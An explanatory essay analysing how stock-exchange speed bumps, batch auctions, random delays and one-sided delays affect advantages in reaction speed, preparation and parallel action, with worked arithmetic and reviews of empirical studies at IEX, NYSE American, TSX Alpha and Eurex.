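# Which kinds of speed advantage a mandated delay can and cannot neutralize

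## What are the three kinds of speed advantage?

A speed advantage is an edge one party has over an opponent because it can act sooner or get more done in the same time. Traders, fighter pilots, chess players and goalkeepers can all benefit from one. Where people find such an edge unfair or dangerous, they sometimes impose a mandated delay, a rule that makes an action wait between being submitted and taking effect. For example, some stock exchanges hold each incoming order for a fraction of a millisecond before executing it, and a bank may hold a large transfer overnight.

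Whether a mandated delay removes a speed advantage depends on where the advantage comes from, and "faster" can mean at least three different things. Here, the faster side is the party with the advantage under discussion, and the slower side is its opponent. The same party can be the faster side in one respect and the slower side in another.

### Reacting, preparing and acting in bulk

Reaction latency is the time between an event and a side's response to it. In a penalty kick, for example, the goalkeeper needs about 200 milliseconds to react and another 700 to dive to one side of the goal, while the ball arrives less than 500 milliseconds after the kick (Bloechle, Audiffren and colleagues, 2024, *It's not all in your feet*). A keeper who waited to see where the ball was going would arrive about 400 milliseconds late, so professional keepers dive early in about 95% of penalties.

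*Height After Side*, a study of goalkeepers' hand movements, caught anticipation and reaction in a single save. Over 88 penalties with an average flight time of 525 milliseconds, the keepers' hands were already moving left or right at least 115 milliseconds before the kick. The hands went high or low only from about 245 milliseconds after it. The keepers anticipated the side and reacted to the height, and those 245 milliseconds are roughly what reacting cost them. (A shorter latency would help less than one might think, incidentally. A keeper who reacted in 10 milliseconds but still took 700 to dive would miss the ball anyway.)

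Planning in advance means working out what to do, including how to respond to possible events, before the moment to act. A chess player who has memorized an opening can play her first fifteen moves in under a minute, even if she thinks slowly, because she or somebody else worked them out beforehand. Her plan includes an answer to each reply she expects from her opponent, so she can recall a move instead of calculating it. A spectator timing her moves couldn't distinguish this from a short reaction latency until the opponent played something she hadn't prepared for and she had to start calculating.

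Parallel action means having many actions under way at the same time, through one channel or several. If someone posts a thousand letters on one day and the post takes two days, a thousand people have a letter two days later, though no letter travels faster than a rival's would. A rival who sends one letter at a time and waits for the answer before writing the next needs four days per correspondent, even if everyone replies at once. Reaching all thousand this way takes about 4,000 days, or eleven years.

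Thinking faster is better understood as a source of the three advantages than as a fourth, because it affects an opponent only through when actions land, how well chosen they are, and how many there are at once. Suppose one mind runs 25 times as fast as another. It can respond to an event sooner, although only the thinking part of its latency shrinks, and it may sense and act no faster than before. It can do 25 days of preparation in a day. It can also handle 25 negotiations in rotation and give each as much thought as its rival gives to one.

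The fast mind might also answer at the same moment as its rival but give a better answer, because in 250 milliseconds it can do the equivalent of 6.25 seconds of thinking. Under the definition above, this counts as planning in advance over a very short period, because the thinking comes before the moment to act, but it could reasonably be treated as a separate kind. I doubt the label matters for judging mandated delays, since a rule about waiting controls when actions take effect and doesn't slow the thinking behind them.

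### Delays and rate limits

Stock exchanges supply the clearest examples of mandated delays, under the name of speed bumps. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, define these as intentional delays between the receipt and the execution of trading orders, and list ten that exchanges had introduced or proposed. The shortest fixed wait is 350 microseconds (about a third of a millisecond), and one proposal allows waits of up to 200 milliseconds. Mandated delays in general come in these forms:

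- A uniform delay is the same fixed wait for every action by every party, like the 350 microseconds on the Investors Exchange in the United States.
- A one-sided delay applies to some parties or kinds of action and not to others.
- Batching collects all the actions that arrive within an interval and treats them as simultaneous.
- A random delay is a wait whose length chance decides, separately for each action.
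- A review window is a period in which somebody can see a submitted action, and stop it, before it takes effect.

A single delay can combine several of these forms. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha used a delay that was both random and one-sided, a wait of 1 to 3 milliseconds that applied only to "liquidity takers", the traders who accept a price that somebody else has already posted. Any delay can also become a review window if someone is watching and has the power to say no. Only two of the ten exchanges on Khapko and Zoican's list, the Investors Exchange and NYSE American, use the uniform delay that most people picture when they hear of such rules, which slows everyone down.

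A delay sets how long each action waits, while a rate limit caps how many actions one account or channel may take in a given time. Under a one-second delay, a party with a thousand orders ready can submit them all now, and they all take effect one second later. Under a rate limit of one order per second with no delay, the first takes effect immediately and the last more than sixteen minutes later. The two rules have similar effects only for dependent steps, meaning actions that a party cannot choose until it knows the result of the previous one. A one-second delay limits those to at most one per second. A rate limit normally applies to each account, so a party can get around it by using many accounts. Preventing that takes a total cap, which limits the combined number or size of one party's actions across all its channels.

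The same distinction came up in December 2018, when DeepMind's AI system AlphaStar won all five games of a match against MaNa, a professional player of the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind had limited both how quickly AlphaStar could react and how many actions it could take in a given time. By the usual measure, actions per minute, the second limit seemed to favor MaNa. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that in the second game AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. In each player's busiest five seconds of that game, the rates were 495 for AlphaStar and 615 for MaNa.

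The averages didn't show when each player acted fastest. MaNa peaked early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar peaked in battle, where each action mattered, and it seems to have saved much of its allowance for those moments. Korzekwa found six occasions on which it kept up more than 500 actions per minute for over five seconds of combat, and no clear case of a human professional doing so. A cap on the number of actions over a long period still lets a party bunch them where they do the most damage.

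AlphaStar had advantages besides its bursts of action. Its agents had up to 200 years of simulated play before the match, which is more advance planning than any person could do. It could also see the whole map at once, which it used to control units in several places at the same time. DeepMind later built a version that had to move a camera around the map as people do, and MaNa beat it. That version also had only half as much training, so it is unclear from that one game whether the camera or the reduced training caused the loss.

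### Boyd's loop

The best-known theory of speed in conflict comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who taught air combat and, in retirement, developed a long briefing on how people win and lose. Boyd described each contestant as repeating four steps: observe, orient, decide and act, or the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of the observations in the light of experience, culture and new information. Acting changes the situation, which gives the contestant something new to observe. The operations research society INFORMS (2010) quotes "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as a common over-simplification of Boyd's work.

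Read literally, the slogan means that the side with the lower reaction latency wins. Reaction latency is the time between an event and the response to it, or one trip round the loop. If one side takes 10 milliseconds per trip and the other takes 250, the faster side completes 25 trips while its opponent completes one, so the slower side acts on a picture that its opponent has had two dozen chances to change. Boyd's own reason was similar. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his 1987 slides, he argued that a faster tempo leaves adversaries unable to form mental images that match what they face.

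Boyd took account of preparation and numbers, which the slogan leaves out. His slides describe how Napoleon drew up plans with a variation for each probable enemy move, and how the outnumbered Mongols used widely separated manoeuvres to seem to be everywhere. He wanted commanders to stretch out the adversary's time as well as compress their own. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) collects similar passages, in which relative tempo and variety of rhythm matter more than absolute speed.

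Faster reactions do not always win, even in table tennis, a sport that one would expect to reward them above nearly everything else. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that the robot Ace responds to the ball in 20.2 milliseconds, against roughly 230 for elite human players. Yet when Ace played seven matches under official rules in April 2025, it won three of five against elite players and lost both against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, attributed the shortfall partly to strategy and partly to hitting the ball with less force and spin than people do, a weakness the team had fixed by December 2025. Ace has since won several matches against ranked professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper*.

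Ace also shows that the kinds of advantage overlap in practice. It learned its strokes entirely in simulation before it played an opponent, so a good part of what looks like reflex is planning in advance.

### Ten milliseconds against 250

The effect of a delay is easier to work out with two imaginary contestants, one who reacts to an event in 10 milliseconds and another who reacts in 250.

The larger number represents a person's reaction time. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a target appeared on a screen, and they took 231 milliseconds on average. One earlier study they list, of 107,413 people, found an average of 261 milliseconds. If anything, these figures understate how long people take in practice, because the task required only one known response to one expected signal. Choosing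 between responses takes longer, and reading a contract takes much longer.

The smaller number represents a machine, and it is a modest choice. It is about half the latency of Ace, which has to swing an arm. Financial markets move much faster. Khapko and Zoican note that the price gaps fast traders race to exploit typically last only a few microseconds.

The faster of these two contestants leads by 240 milliseconds, or by a factor of 25. Adding the same delay to both shrinks the ratio but leaves the difference unchanged, so it matters which measure someone means when they call a contest equal.

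People often claim that a uniform delay equalizes reaction speed but leaves intact the advantages of planning in advance and acting in parallel. The claim is appealing because a 240-millisecond lead looks negligible next to a wait of a minute or a day. AI makes the question pressing because a single system could have all three advantages over people at once, and slowing the interfaces it acts through is a remedy that doesn't require understanding what goes on inside it.

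## Does delaying everyone take away the faster side's lead?

Suppose two contestants see an event at the same moment, and the one whose action takes effect first wins the whole prize. The faster side's action takes effect 10 milliseconds after the event and the slower side's after 250. A uniform delay of one second moves these times to 1.01 and 1.25 seconds, so the faster side still wins by 240 milliseconds. A delay of a minute or a year would produce the same winner, because it adds the same amount to both times.

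Delaying everyone equally does not take away the faster side's lead in a single race that the first arrival wins, contrary to the common claim. Even a lead of 240 milliseconds decides the race after a one-minute wait, because only the order of arrival matters. Two people who join a queue a quarter of a second apart leave it in the same order, however slowly the queue moves. Mavroudis and Melton (2019), in *Libra*, compared the rules that exchanges use to sequence orders and concluded that fixed delays help only when they apply to some traders and not to others.

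### Contests with many rounds

A uniform delay shrinks the faster side's lead much more in a contest made of dependent steps, because each step takes a party's reaction latency plus the delay. With no delay, the faster side completes 6,000 steps a minute and the slower side 240, a ratio of 25 to 1. With a one-second delay, they complete about 59 and 48, a ratio of about 1.24 to 1. With a ten-second delay, the faster side completes only about 2% more steps than the slower side.

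In general, if the faster side's latency is *a*, the slower side's is *b*, and the delay is *D*, the faster side takes (*b* + *D*) / (*a* + *D*) steps for each one its opponent takes. Limiting it to 10% more steps than its opponent requires a delay of roughly ten times the lead, which here is 2.4 seconds. By the same arithmetic, if a committee needs a day for each step and a machine needs a second, every step would have to wait about ten days.

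The delay evens out how often the two sides act, but it doesn't shrink the lead in time. Without a delay, the faster side finishes ten dependent steps in 0.1 seconds and the slower side in 2.5. With the one-second delay they finish in 10.1 and 12.5 seconds, so the gap is 2.4 seconds either way. In a race to get through ten locked doors, the faster side still wins. The delay helps the slower side when the outcome depends on how many times each can respond to the other, as in a negotiation or the kind of fight Boyd had in mind.

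### Delaying one side only

A rule that delays only the faster side can reverse a single race. If the faster side leads by 240 milliseconds, the slower side wins once the delay exceeds that lead. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the faster side still wins by 40. Latencies vary from one race to the next, so in practice the delay has to exceed nearly every lead that occurs, not just the average one.

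It is hard to know whom to delay, because no firm will volunteer that it is the faster side, and a firm that is faster in one race may be slower in the next. Exchanges therefore delay certain kinds of action instead of certain kinds of trader. This can work because of the race over stale quotes, which happens all day on stock exchanges.

A market maker posts standing offers to buy and sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Say she offers to buy a share at $9.99 and to sell one at $10.01, and then news makes the share worth $10.10. Her offer to sell is now stale, and anyone who accepts it before she withdraws it gains nine cents a share at her expense. She sends a cancellation while other traders, known as snipers, send orders to buy. The exchange handles these messages one at a time in the order they arrive.

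A market maker can lose the race to cancel an outdated quote even if she is as fast as everyone else. If she is one of ten equally fast firms that see the news, her cancellation has to arrive before the other nine firms' orders, so she loses nine times out of ten. A uniform delay wouldn't help her, because all ten messages would wait equally long and arrive in the same order. Market makers recover such losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and every other investor who trades with them pays for it.

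Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, favor a rule that delays every order except cancellations. If a market maker takes 250 milliseconds to react, each of nine snipers takes 10, and the delay is one second, the snipers' orders take effect after 1.01 seconds and her cancellation after 0.25, which is 760 milliseconds earlier. The number of snipers no longer matters, because they all wait. The exchange also doesn't have to work out who is fast, and a firm that makes markets in one share and snipes in another is exempt only when it cancels.

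Exempting cancellations from the delay also protects market makers from investors who have done research, though. In Baldauf and Mollner's model, some investors do costly research and then send orders to several exchanges at once. The orders land at slightly different times, so fast traders can see the first one execute and react before the others arrive. Snipers rush to buy ahead of the investor, and market makers rush to cancel their quotes. The exemption stops the snipers but still lets market makers cancel before the remaining orders arrive, and an investor whose remaining orders go unfilled earns less from the research.

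They accept this, and they think the ability to cancel in time is largely why the gap between buying and selling prices has narrowed as markets have sped up. They object to snipers profiting from information that somebody else produced. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2020) makes the argument formally. In its model, a market can trade off narrow gaps against informative prices, but sniping leaves it with less of both than it could have. Delaying everything but cancellations fixes that in the model, and so does batching.

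Critics question whether it is fair to delay some kinds of order and not others, and point out that the first to benefit are fast market makers, not the slow traders most people have in mind. Baldauf and Mollner reply that the rule applies regardless of who the trader is, and that competition among market makers will probably pass some or all of the gain on to other traders. Several exchanges have adopted delays of this type, including Eurex and the Moscow Exchange in 2019, but the US securities regulator, the SEC, rejected one. Zwirb's *SEC Rejects Cboe EDGA Exchange-Proposed Trading Speed Bump* describes the plan, which would have held incoming executable orders for up to four milliseconds while letting traders cancel or revise their resting orders immediately.

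Some of the unease seems justified, because a one-sided delay hands the advantage to the other side instead of removing it. Mavroudis and Melton propose that an exchange is fair about speed if a slower participant never has more than an even chance of beating a faster one. A one-sided delay breaks that condition as soon as it is long enough to work. Their own design still includes an optional exemption for cancellations, because they say markets commonly treat the two sides differently. A one-sided delay also does nothing for races between two snipers, who wait equally long, or between two market makers. It may not end spending on speed either, since in a model by Aoyagi (2021), fast traders' demand for speed can rise as the exchange lengthens the delay.

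### Batching

With batching, one order counts as earlier than another only if it lands in an earlier batch. Suppose an exchange collects orders for ten seconds, treats them all as simultaneous, and then starts again. The faster side's 240-millisecond lead matters only if an interval ends after its order arrives and before its opponent's does. This happens when the event falls between 250 and 10 milliseconds before the close, which is 2.4% of the interval. Otherwise both orders land in the same batch. If a coin toss settles those ties, the faster side wins 51.2% of races.

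When each step depends on the outcome of the one before, the delay makes both sides move at exactly the same pace. Each side learns the outcome when the batch closes and has ten seconds to reply, so each takes six steps a minute. The slower side keeps up as long as it reacts within ten seconds.

The 2.4% figure assumes that the event is timed independently of the clock. Anyone who controls the timing of the event can aim for the window. An announcement 100 milliseconds before the close reaches both sides, but only the faster one can act on it in that batch, so the slower side loses every time. The exchange could reduce this advantage by closing at unpredictable times.

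The way a batch is processed matters as much as its length. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes the frequent batch auction, a better method for markets than settling ties by coin toss. Traders submit sealed orders during a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and can withdraw them freely until it ends. The exchange then finds the price at which the total quantities to buy and sell match, and all trades happen at that price. If orders at exactly that price can't all be filled, the exchange fills them in proportion to their size, and arriving earlier in the interval gives no advantage. Unfilled orders carry over and take precedence over newer ones at the same price.

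The market maker from the earlier example has a stale offer at $10.01 for a share now worth $10.10. Her cancellation works if it arrives before the auction closes. If it arrives too late, nine snipers are bidding for her shares in that auction, and each would rather pay $10.05 than go without. They push the price to about $10.10, so she sells at roughly what the share is worth. Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted competition over price to replace competition over speed, and here it does so even for a market maker who never saw the news.

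A human market maker would depend entirely on this second protection, the machines bidding against each other. A tenth of a second is long compared with the leads the proposal was meant for, those between trading firms' machines, which were already below a millisecond at the time. But it is much less than 240 milliseconds, so the slower contestant would always miss the batch that the faster one caught. The second protection fails if only one sniper is watching, because it can bid $10.01 and keep the nine cents. A contest between just two parties has no rival bidders, so the interval itself has to be long enough for the slower one to make the same batch.

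Blockchains also process trades in batches, but under different auction rules. They execute transactions in blocks at regular intervals, and many order the transactions within each block by fee. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (Jia and Yu, 2026) models traders competing for a stale price on such a chain. When two traders' transactions land in the same block, the one with the higher fee wins; otherwise the earlier one wins, whatever its fee. Shortening the interval makes rivals less likely to land in the same block, so the competition depends more on speed and less on fees, even though nobody's messages travel any faster. After the blockchain Base cut its effective interval from two seconds to 200 milliseconds in July 2025, these traders' net profits rose by 40%, because they paid much less in fees.

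Bidding for priority transfers the value of speed to whoever builds the block and collects the fees, not to the liquidity providers whose prices were stale. In Jia and Yu's model, a provider trying to withdraw her money doesn't bid for priority, so if her withdrawal and the trade against her wait for the same block, the trade goes first. A longer interval between blocks therefore makes it harder for her to withdraw in time, although it neutralizes the lead one fast trader has over another.

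Running cancellations first within each block would solve that, and *The Monotone Priority System* (2026) describes a scheme that would allow it. Each program on the chain assigns priority numbers to the kinds of request it accepts, and a valid block runs requests with higher numbers first. An exchange could then rank cancellations above purchases, which would have the same effect as exempting cancellations from a delay.

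Longer intervals make a batch fairer to the slower side, but they delay new prices, because no trade can happen between closings. With ten-second intervals, the average order waits five seconds, and information that arrives just after a closing waits nearly ten. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the total cost as U-shaped in the length of the interval, since short intervals leave some sniping in place and long ones leave prices out of date. The best length depends partly on how news arrives. If news comes on a schedule, one auction per announcement is about right, according to research that Aldridge surveys. If it comes unpredictably, auctions should be far more frequent than news, because traders can't respond until the next auction. Jia and Yu find a similar compromise on blockchains, where the money available for trading peaks at an intermediate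 speed.

Much of this delay comes from running batches on a fixed schedule. Mavroudis and Melton's design, Libra, instead starts a timer when the first order arrives and treats all orders that arrive before it runs out as tied. With a timer slightly longer than 240 milliseconds, the slower contestant's action would always arrive in time, and each side would win half the races. A fixed ten-second schedule makes them wait about five seconds on average and still leaves the faster side slightly ahead.

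A fast participant can exploit the timer by starting it deliberately. Mavroudis and Melton give the example of a share trading at $1.00 under a three-millisecond timer. Just before scheduled news, a trader bids one cent, an offer nobody will accept. The timer starts, the news comes out, and the trader places a real order just before the batch closes, while slower rivals are still reacting. Libra therefore runs a separate timer for each price, so the one-cent bid starts only the timer for one-cent orders. A trader can still start the right timer with a tiny order at the right price, but within a batch Libra executes each participant's oldest order first, so the tiny order uses up that trader's turn. Both defenses depend on details of how markets work, and a designer using the timer for another kind of contest would need to find equivalents.

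### Random delays

With a random delay, the slower side wins if its wait is shorter than its opponent's by more than the opponent's usual lead. Khapko and Zoican ran a laboratory market in which some rounds had a delay of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds with equal probability. If each side draws separately from those three values, there are nine equally likely pairs of waits. The slower side wins in the three pairs where its wait is shorter. The faster side wins in the other six, including the three where the waits are equal and it keeps its usual lead of 240 milliseconds, so its overall chance is two in three.

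Suppose instead that the wait can be any length from zero up to some maximum *D*, all equally likely, and call the faster side's lead *g*. Draw a square with sides of length *D*, with the faster side's wait along the bottom and the slower side's up the side. Every point in the square is then an equally likely pair of waits. The slower side wins only where its opponent's wait is longer than its own by more than *g*. Those points form a right triangle in one corner, with two sides of length *D* − *g* and an area of (*D* − *g*)² / 2. Dividing by the area of the square gives the slower side's chance, so the faster side's chance of winning is

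1 − (1 − *g*/*D*)² / 2.

The formula holds when *D* is at least as large as *g*. If *D* is smaller, the faster side always wins. For a lead of 240 milliseconds, the formula gives the faster side a 71% chance of winning if waits run up to one second and a 52% chance if they run up to ten.

Only the spread of possible delays affects whether the faster side keeps its lead. Delaying everyone by a random one to three milliseconds would work like a random delay of zero to two, because the extra millisecond applies to both sides and cancels out.

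*Libra* contains a worked example whose result differs from the formula's. The faster side has a lead of one millisecond, and each order gets a separate, uniformly random delay of up to two milliseconds. Mavroudis and Melton calculate that in 25% of races both orders fall within the period when either could come first, and conclude that the faster side wins 75% of the time. That figure counts only the races the slower side has no chance of winning. As they correctly state, the slower side wins half of the remaining 25%, so it wins 12.5% of all races and the faster side wins 87.5%, which matches the formula.

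The slip matters because they go on to calculate that two-millisecond batches let the slower side win 25% of races, which makes batching and random delays look equally good. Batching is better. An action waits half the maximum on average under either rule, so a fair comparison sets the maximum wait equal to the batch interval and settles ties within a batch by coin toss:

| Batch interval or maximum random wait | Faster side wins under batching | Faster side wins under random delay |
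|---|---|---|
| 0.24 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 0.48 seconds | 75% | 87.5% |
| 1 second | 62% | 71% |
| 2.4 seconds | 55% | 59.5% |
| 10 seconds | 51.2% | 52.4% |

When the wait is much longer than the lead, a random delay leaves the faster side about twice as much of its advantage, so it has to be about twice as long to have the same effect.

A party that controls when an event happens can guarantee the faster side a win in a ten-second batch by timing the event just before the batch closes. A random delay has no closing moment to exploit, so with a delay of up to ten seconds, the faster side's chance of winning stays at 52% whenever the event happens. That figure applies when each side acts only once. Mavroudis and Melton point out that a trader can send several copies of the same order and benefit from whichever draws the shortest wait.

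## What happened when exchanges slowed trading down?

A uniform delay leaves the order of arrival in a race unchanged, while a one-sided delay can reverse it. If traders understand this, they should pay as much for speed under a uniform delay as under no delay, and less under a one-sided delay. Trading firms keep their spending on technology secret, so Khapko and Zoican built a laboratory market to test this.

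### A race among students

In September 2019, 56 University of Toronto undergraduates took part in an experiment in sixteen groups of three and two groups of four, which stayed the same for 32 rounds. In each round, a computer acting as the market maker mistakenly offered an asset worth 100 tokens for nothing. The student whose order arrived first got the 100 tokens, unless the computer withdrew the offer before any order arrived. At the end, one randomly chosen round was paid out at 50 Canadian cents a token, so a win could be worth C$50.

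Before each race the students received 10 or 20 tokens, chose how many to spend on speed, and kept the rest. An order took a random time to arrive, averaging five seconds for a student who spent nothing and 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds for one who spent everything, depending on the quality of the group's technology. The computer took five seconds on average to withdraw its offer. In most rounds the exchange then added a delay averaging one, three or five seconds. The delay was either fixed or random, and it either applied to the computer or exempted it.

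Khapko and Zoican discarded the first four rounds as practice. In the rest, the students spent these shares of their tokens on speed:

| Rule | Share spent on speed |
|---|---|
| No delay | 75.0% |
| Fixed delay for students and computer | 75.1% |
| Random delay for students and computer | 71.1% |
| Fixed delay for students only | 60.3% |
| Random delay for students only | 58.7% |

One-sided delays cut spending on speed by about a fifth, while the uniform delay did not change it. Lengthening a fixed one-sided delay from one second to five cut spending by about a sixth. Whether the delay was fixed or random made no significant difference. Khapko and Zoican's model had predicted that students would spend more as a random delay for everyone got longer, but spending, if anything, fell slightly. With only 56 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

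The one-sided delay didn't stop the race because the students were racing each other as well as the computer. If the students' orders wait five seconds and the computer's withdrawal doesn't, there is a 37% chance that the offer is still there when the wait ends. If it is, the race goes on from that point as it would have without a delay. The five-second delay therefore reduces the expected prize from 100 tokens to 37, while a one-second delay reduces it to 82.

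Spending on speed can still be worthwhile when a delay shrinks the prize for winning a race. By Khapko and Zoican's formula, a student whose group has the best technology and whose two rivals have each spent everything wins 32% of races if she also spends everything and less than 5% if she spends nothing. That difference is worth about 28 tokens to her without a delay and just over 10 with the five-second one-sided delay. With the delay, she still gains slightly by spending everything if she has 10 tokens, but loses if she has 20.

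Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured races between trading firms in the shares of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. According to Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024), they found that these races made up 22% of daily trading volume, and that six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

The students could buy only a shorter reaction latency. Each had one order and nothing to work out beforehand, so the experiment didn't test how a delay affects planning in advance or acting in parallel. The computer also couldn't change its price, so the experiment produced no evidence about spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices. That evidence has to come from real exchanges.

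### IEX's delay is one-sided in practice

The Investors Exchange (IEX) became a US stock exchange in 2016. Every incoming order passes through 38 miles of coiled fiber-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) point out in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* that this delay is one-sided in practice, because some orders already on the exchange change price without waiting. Khapko and Zoican list it as a delay for everyone, and Aldridge calls it uniform, which is right for incoming orders.

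These are pegged orders, which have no fixed price. The trader asks the exchange to keep the order's price in line with a reference, such as the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges. When the reference moves, IEX's software reprices the order inside the exchange, so the new price never passes through the coil.

IEX's delay is slightly longer than the time news of a price change takes to arrive from other exchanges. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on IEX's rules, information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centers in New Jersey. IEX can therefore learn of a price change elsewhere within about 341 microseconds, while a sniper's order has to wait 350 microseconds at IEX. Even if the sniper saw the news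 instantly and the order reached IEX instantly, IEX could move the stale price before the order took effect.

The owner of a pegged order doesn't need to be fast, because the exchange reprices the order for her. A human who takes 250 milliseconds to react couldn't use a head start of 350 microseconds herself, since her reaction takes about 700 times as long.

The same confusion over names arises at the London Metal Exchange, which began a trial of an eight-millisecond delay for gold and silver futures in March 2020. Le Moign lists the delay as symmetrical, but it applied to new orders and not to cancellations, so it was the one-sided rule that Baldauf and Mollner favor.

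Le Moign cites a study by Hu, who found that spreads narrowed by 1.8 to 2.9 hundredths of a percentage point, or about 3%, when IEX became an exchange. She treats this as a result about a uniform delay, but a uniform delay doesn't protect market makers from snipers. IEX reprices pegged orders without the delay, which explains the narrower spreads. Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain also found narrower spreads across the US market, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde urge caution because IEX had only about 2% of US share trading. Its share has since grown to more than 4%, and to about 8.5% of trading on exchanges, according to the options clearing house OCC (2026).

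NYSE American, a smaller exchange run by the New York Stock Exchange, adopted a 350-microsecond delay on all orders in July 2017. Le Moign reports that average spreads then rose by 40% and daily volume fell by 8%, and that the exchange dropped the delay in November 2019. These numbers come from the exchange's own before-and-after comparison, which can't separate the effect of the delay from that of other changes in those two years. Still, they don't support the idea that slowing everyone equally protects market makers.

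### Delays reach US options

IEX has now taken its approach to options. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date. One stock can have hundreds or thousands of options, one for each combination of price and date, and a market maker may have to update all of them when the stock's price moves. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion puts the number of listed options in the United States at about 1.5 million, against 11,000 stocks, and market makers supply more than 99% of the standing offers.

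On IEX Options, every incoming order waits 350 microseconds while IEX's software monitors eleven other exchanges for signs that a price is about to change. The software cancels or reprices market makers' quotes that are going stale. The SEC approved the plan in September 2025. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of US trading in options on shares, challenged the approval in court, arguing among other things that the rule discriminates unfairly. The court rejected the challenge on May 29, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) notes that the SEC had acknowledged that the mechanism would directly benefit some market makers over other participants.

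The SEC rejected Cboe's four-millisecond delay in February 2020, a decision that is hard to reconcile with its later approval of IEX's rule if one considers only the race between snipers and market makers. Cboe wanted to delay orders that would trade immediately, and the SEC found that it had not shown the delay would avoid unfair discrimination. IEX delays every incoming order, and its software can update quotes during the delay. The two rules affect a sniper in much the same way, because under either one the stale price can disappear before the sniper's order takes effect. They differ for the market maker, who has to be fairly fast to benefit from Cboe's four milliseconds but can be slow on IEX, where the exchange updates her quotes.

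IEX Options opened on October 2, 2026, so there has been little time to compare trading before and after.

### TSX Alpha

TSX Alpha introduced a random, one-sided delay in September 2015. Market makers could avoid it if their standing orders were large enough. Researchers still disagree about the result.

Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that spreads widened by 0.006 percentage points. The likely cause, which Khapko and Zoican describe, is that fast market makers could see trades on other Canadian exchanges and cancel their offers on Alpha before the rest of an investor's order got through the delay. Baldauf and Mollner accept the same drawback in their proposal.

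Anderson and colleagues studied the same change and found no harm to the market as a whole. In the published version, they reported a slight improvement, which they attribute to a larger share of trading by retail investors, who mostly don't care about a few milliseconds.

Alpha also changed its fees on the same day. The new "inverted" fees favored traders who accept a posted price over those who post one. Aramian and Comerton-Forde point out that the fees alone may have attracted the retail orders. A study that compares Alpha before and after September 2015 measures the combined effect of the delay, the minimum size and the fees, so either result provides little evidence of what the delay alone did.

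### Where the fast traders go

When one exchange imposes a delay and its rival doesn't, traders who need speed can send their orders to the rival. Brolley and Cimon's *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery* (2018) models the consequences with two exchanges, one of which delays orders that accept a posted price.

By the time a delayed order arrives, the price may be gone. Snipers and other traders who can't accept that risk move to the exchange without a delay. Market makers on the delayed exchange then lose less to snipers and narrow their spreads, which draws in investors who don't mind waiting. Market makers on the undelayed exchange face more snipers than before, so they widen theirs. In this model the delay moves part of the harm to another exchange, and investors as a whole end up worse off, partly because those on the delayed exchange lose something by waiting.

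In June 2019, Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, began delaying orders that would otherwise trade immediately, by three milliseconds in options on French shares and by one millisecond in options on German shares. The French delay was longer because those shares trade near London, so news of a price change takes longer to reach market makers at Eurex. Many of the French options had close equivalents on Euronext in Paris, which had no delay, and the two exchanges split the trading almost evenly.

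Le Moign compared every recorded trade in French options on Eurex and Euronext in 2019. Her basic method subtracts the change on Euronext from the change on Eurex over the same weeks, so that anything affecting both exchanges cancels out. On that measure, Eurex's volume fell by about 5% and its spreads narrowed by about a tenth. She reports the narrowing as 15.9% in her text, but the estimate in her results is −0.0159, against an average spread of about 0.16 in her data.

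This method assumes that the delay on Eurex had no effect on Euronext, which is exactly what the displacement theory denies. Le Moign therefore ran a second comparison, using options that traded only on Euronext as the benchmark. Here is how her results compare with the model:

| | Brolley and Cimon's prediction | Le Moign's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads on the delayed exchange | Narrower | Narrower |
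| Spreads on the undelayed exchange | Wider | Narrower |
| Fast traders | Move to the undelayed exchange | Fewer on Eurex; no clear increase on Euronext |
| Volume on the delayed exchange | Can rise | Fell slightly at first; no significant change over three months |

The evidence on where fast traders went is mixed. Le Moign couldn't see who was trading, so she used trades within ten microseconds of each other as a sign of fast traders. After the delay, the share of volume from these trades rose from 26% to 35% on Euronext and fell from 17% to 16% on Eurex. The raw figures suggest that fast traders moved from Eurex to Euronext, but only the fall on Eurex was significant after she adjusted for the type of option and changes in the benchmark.

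Le Moign suggests that Euronext's spreads narrowed because newcomers from Eurex increased competition there, or because three milliseconds was too short to separate the two kinds of trader. Another possible explanation is a problem with the benchmark, the options that traded solely on Euronext. After she matched the samples, only 942 of about 44,000 options were in this group, and they traded rarely. Relative to them, spreads fell by 0.085 on Eurex and by 0.072 on Euronext, around half the average spread in each case. A three-millisecond delay on one exchange seems unlikely to have halved spreads on both. If spreads on the benchmark options happened to widen that summer, both exchanges would seem to improve. The two falls differ by about 0.012, close to the estimate from her simpler comparison.

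The French market regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers, also found narrower spreads on both exchanges, but cautioned that the effect on Euronext needed confirming over time. The best test so far therefore counts against the prediction that the undelayed exchange suffers, though not decisively. Eurex was satisfied enough to extend the delay to all its options on shares and share indexes by February 2022.

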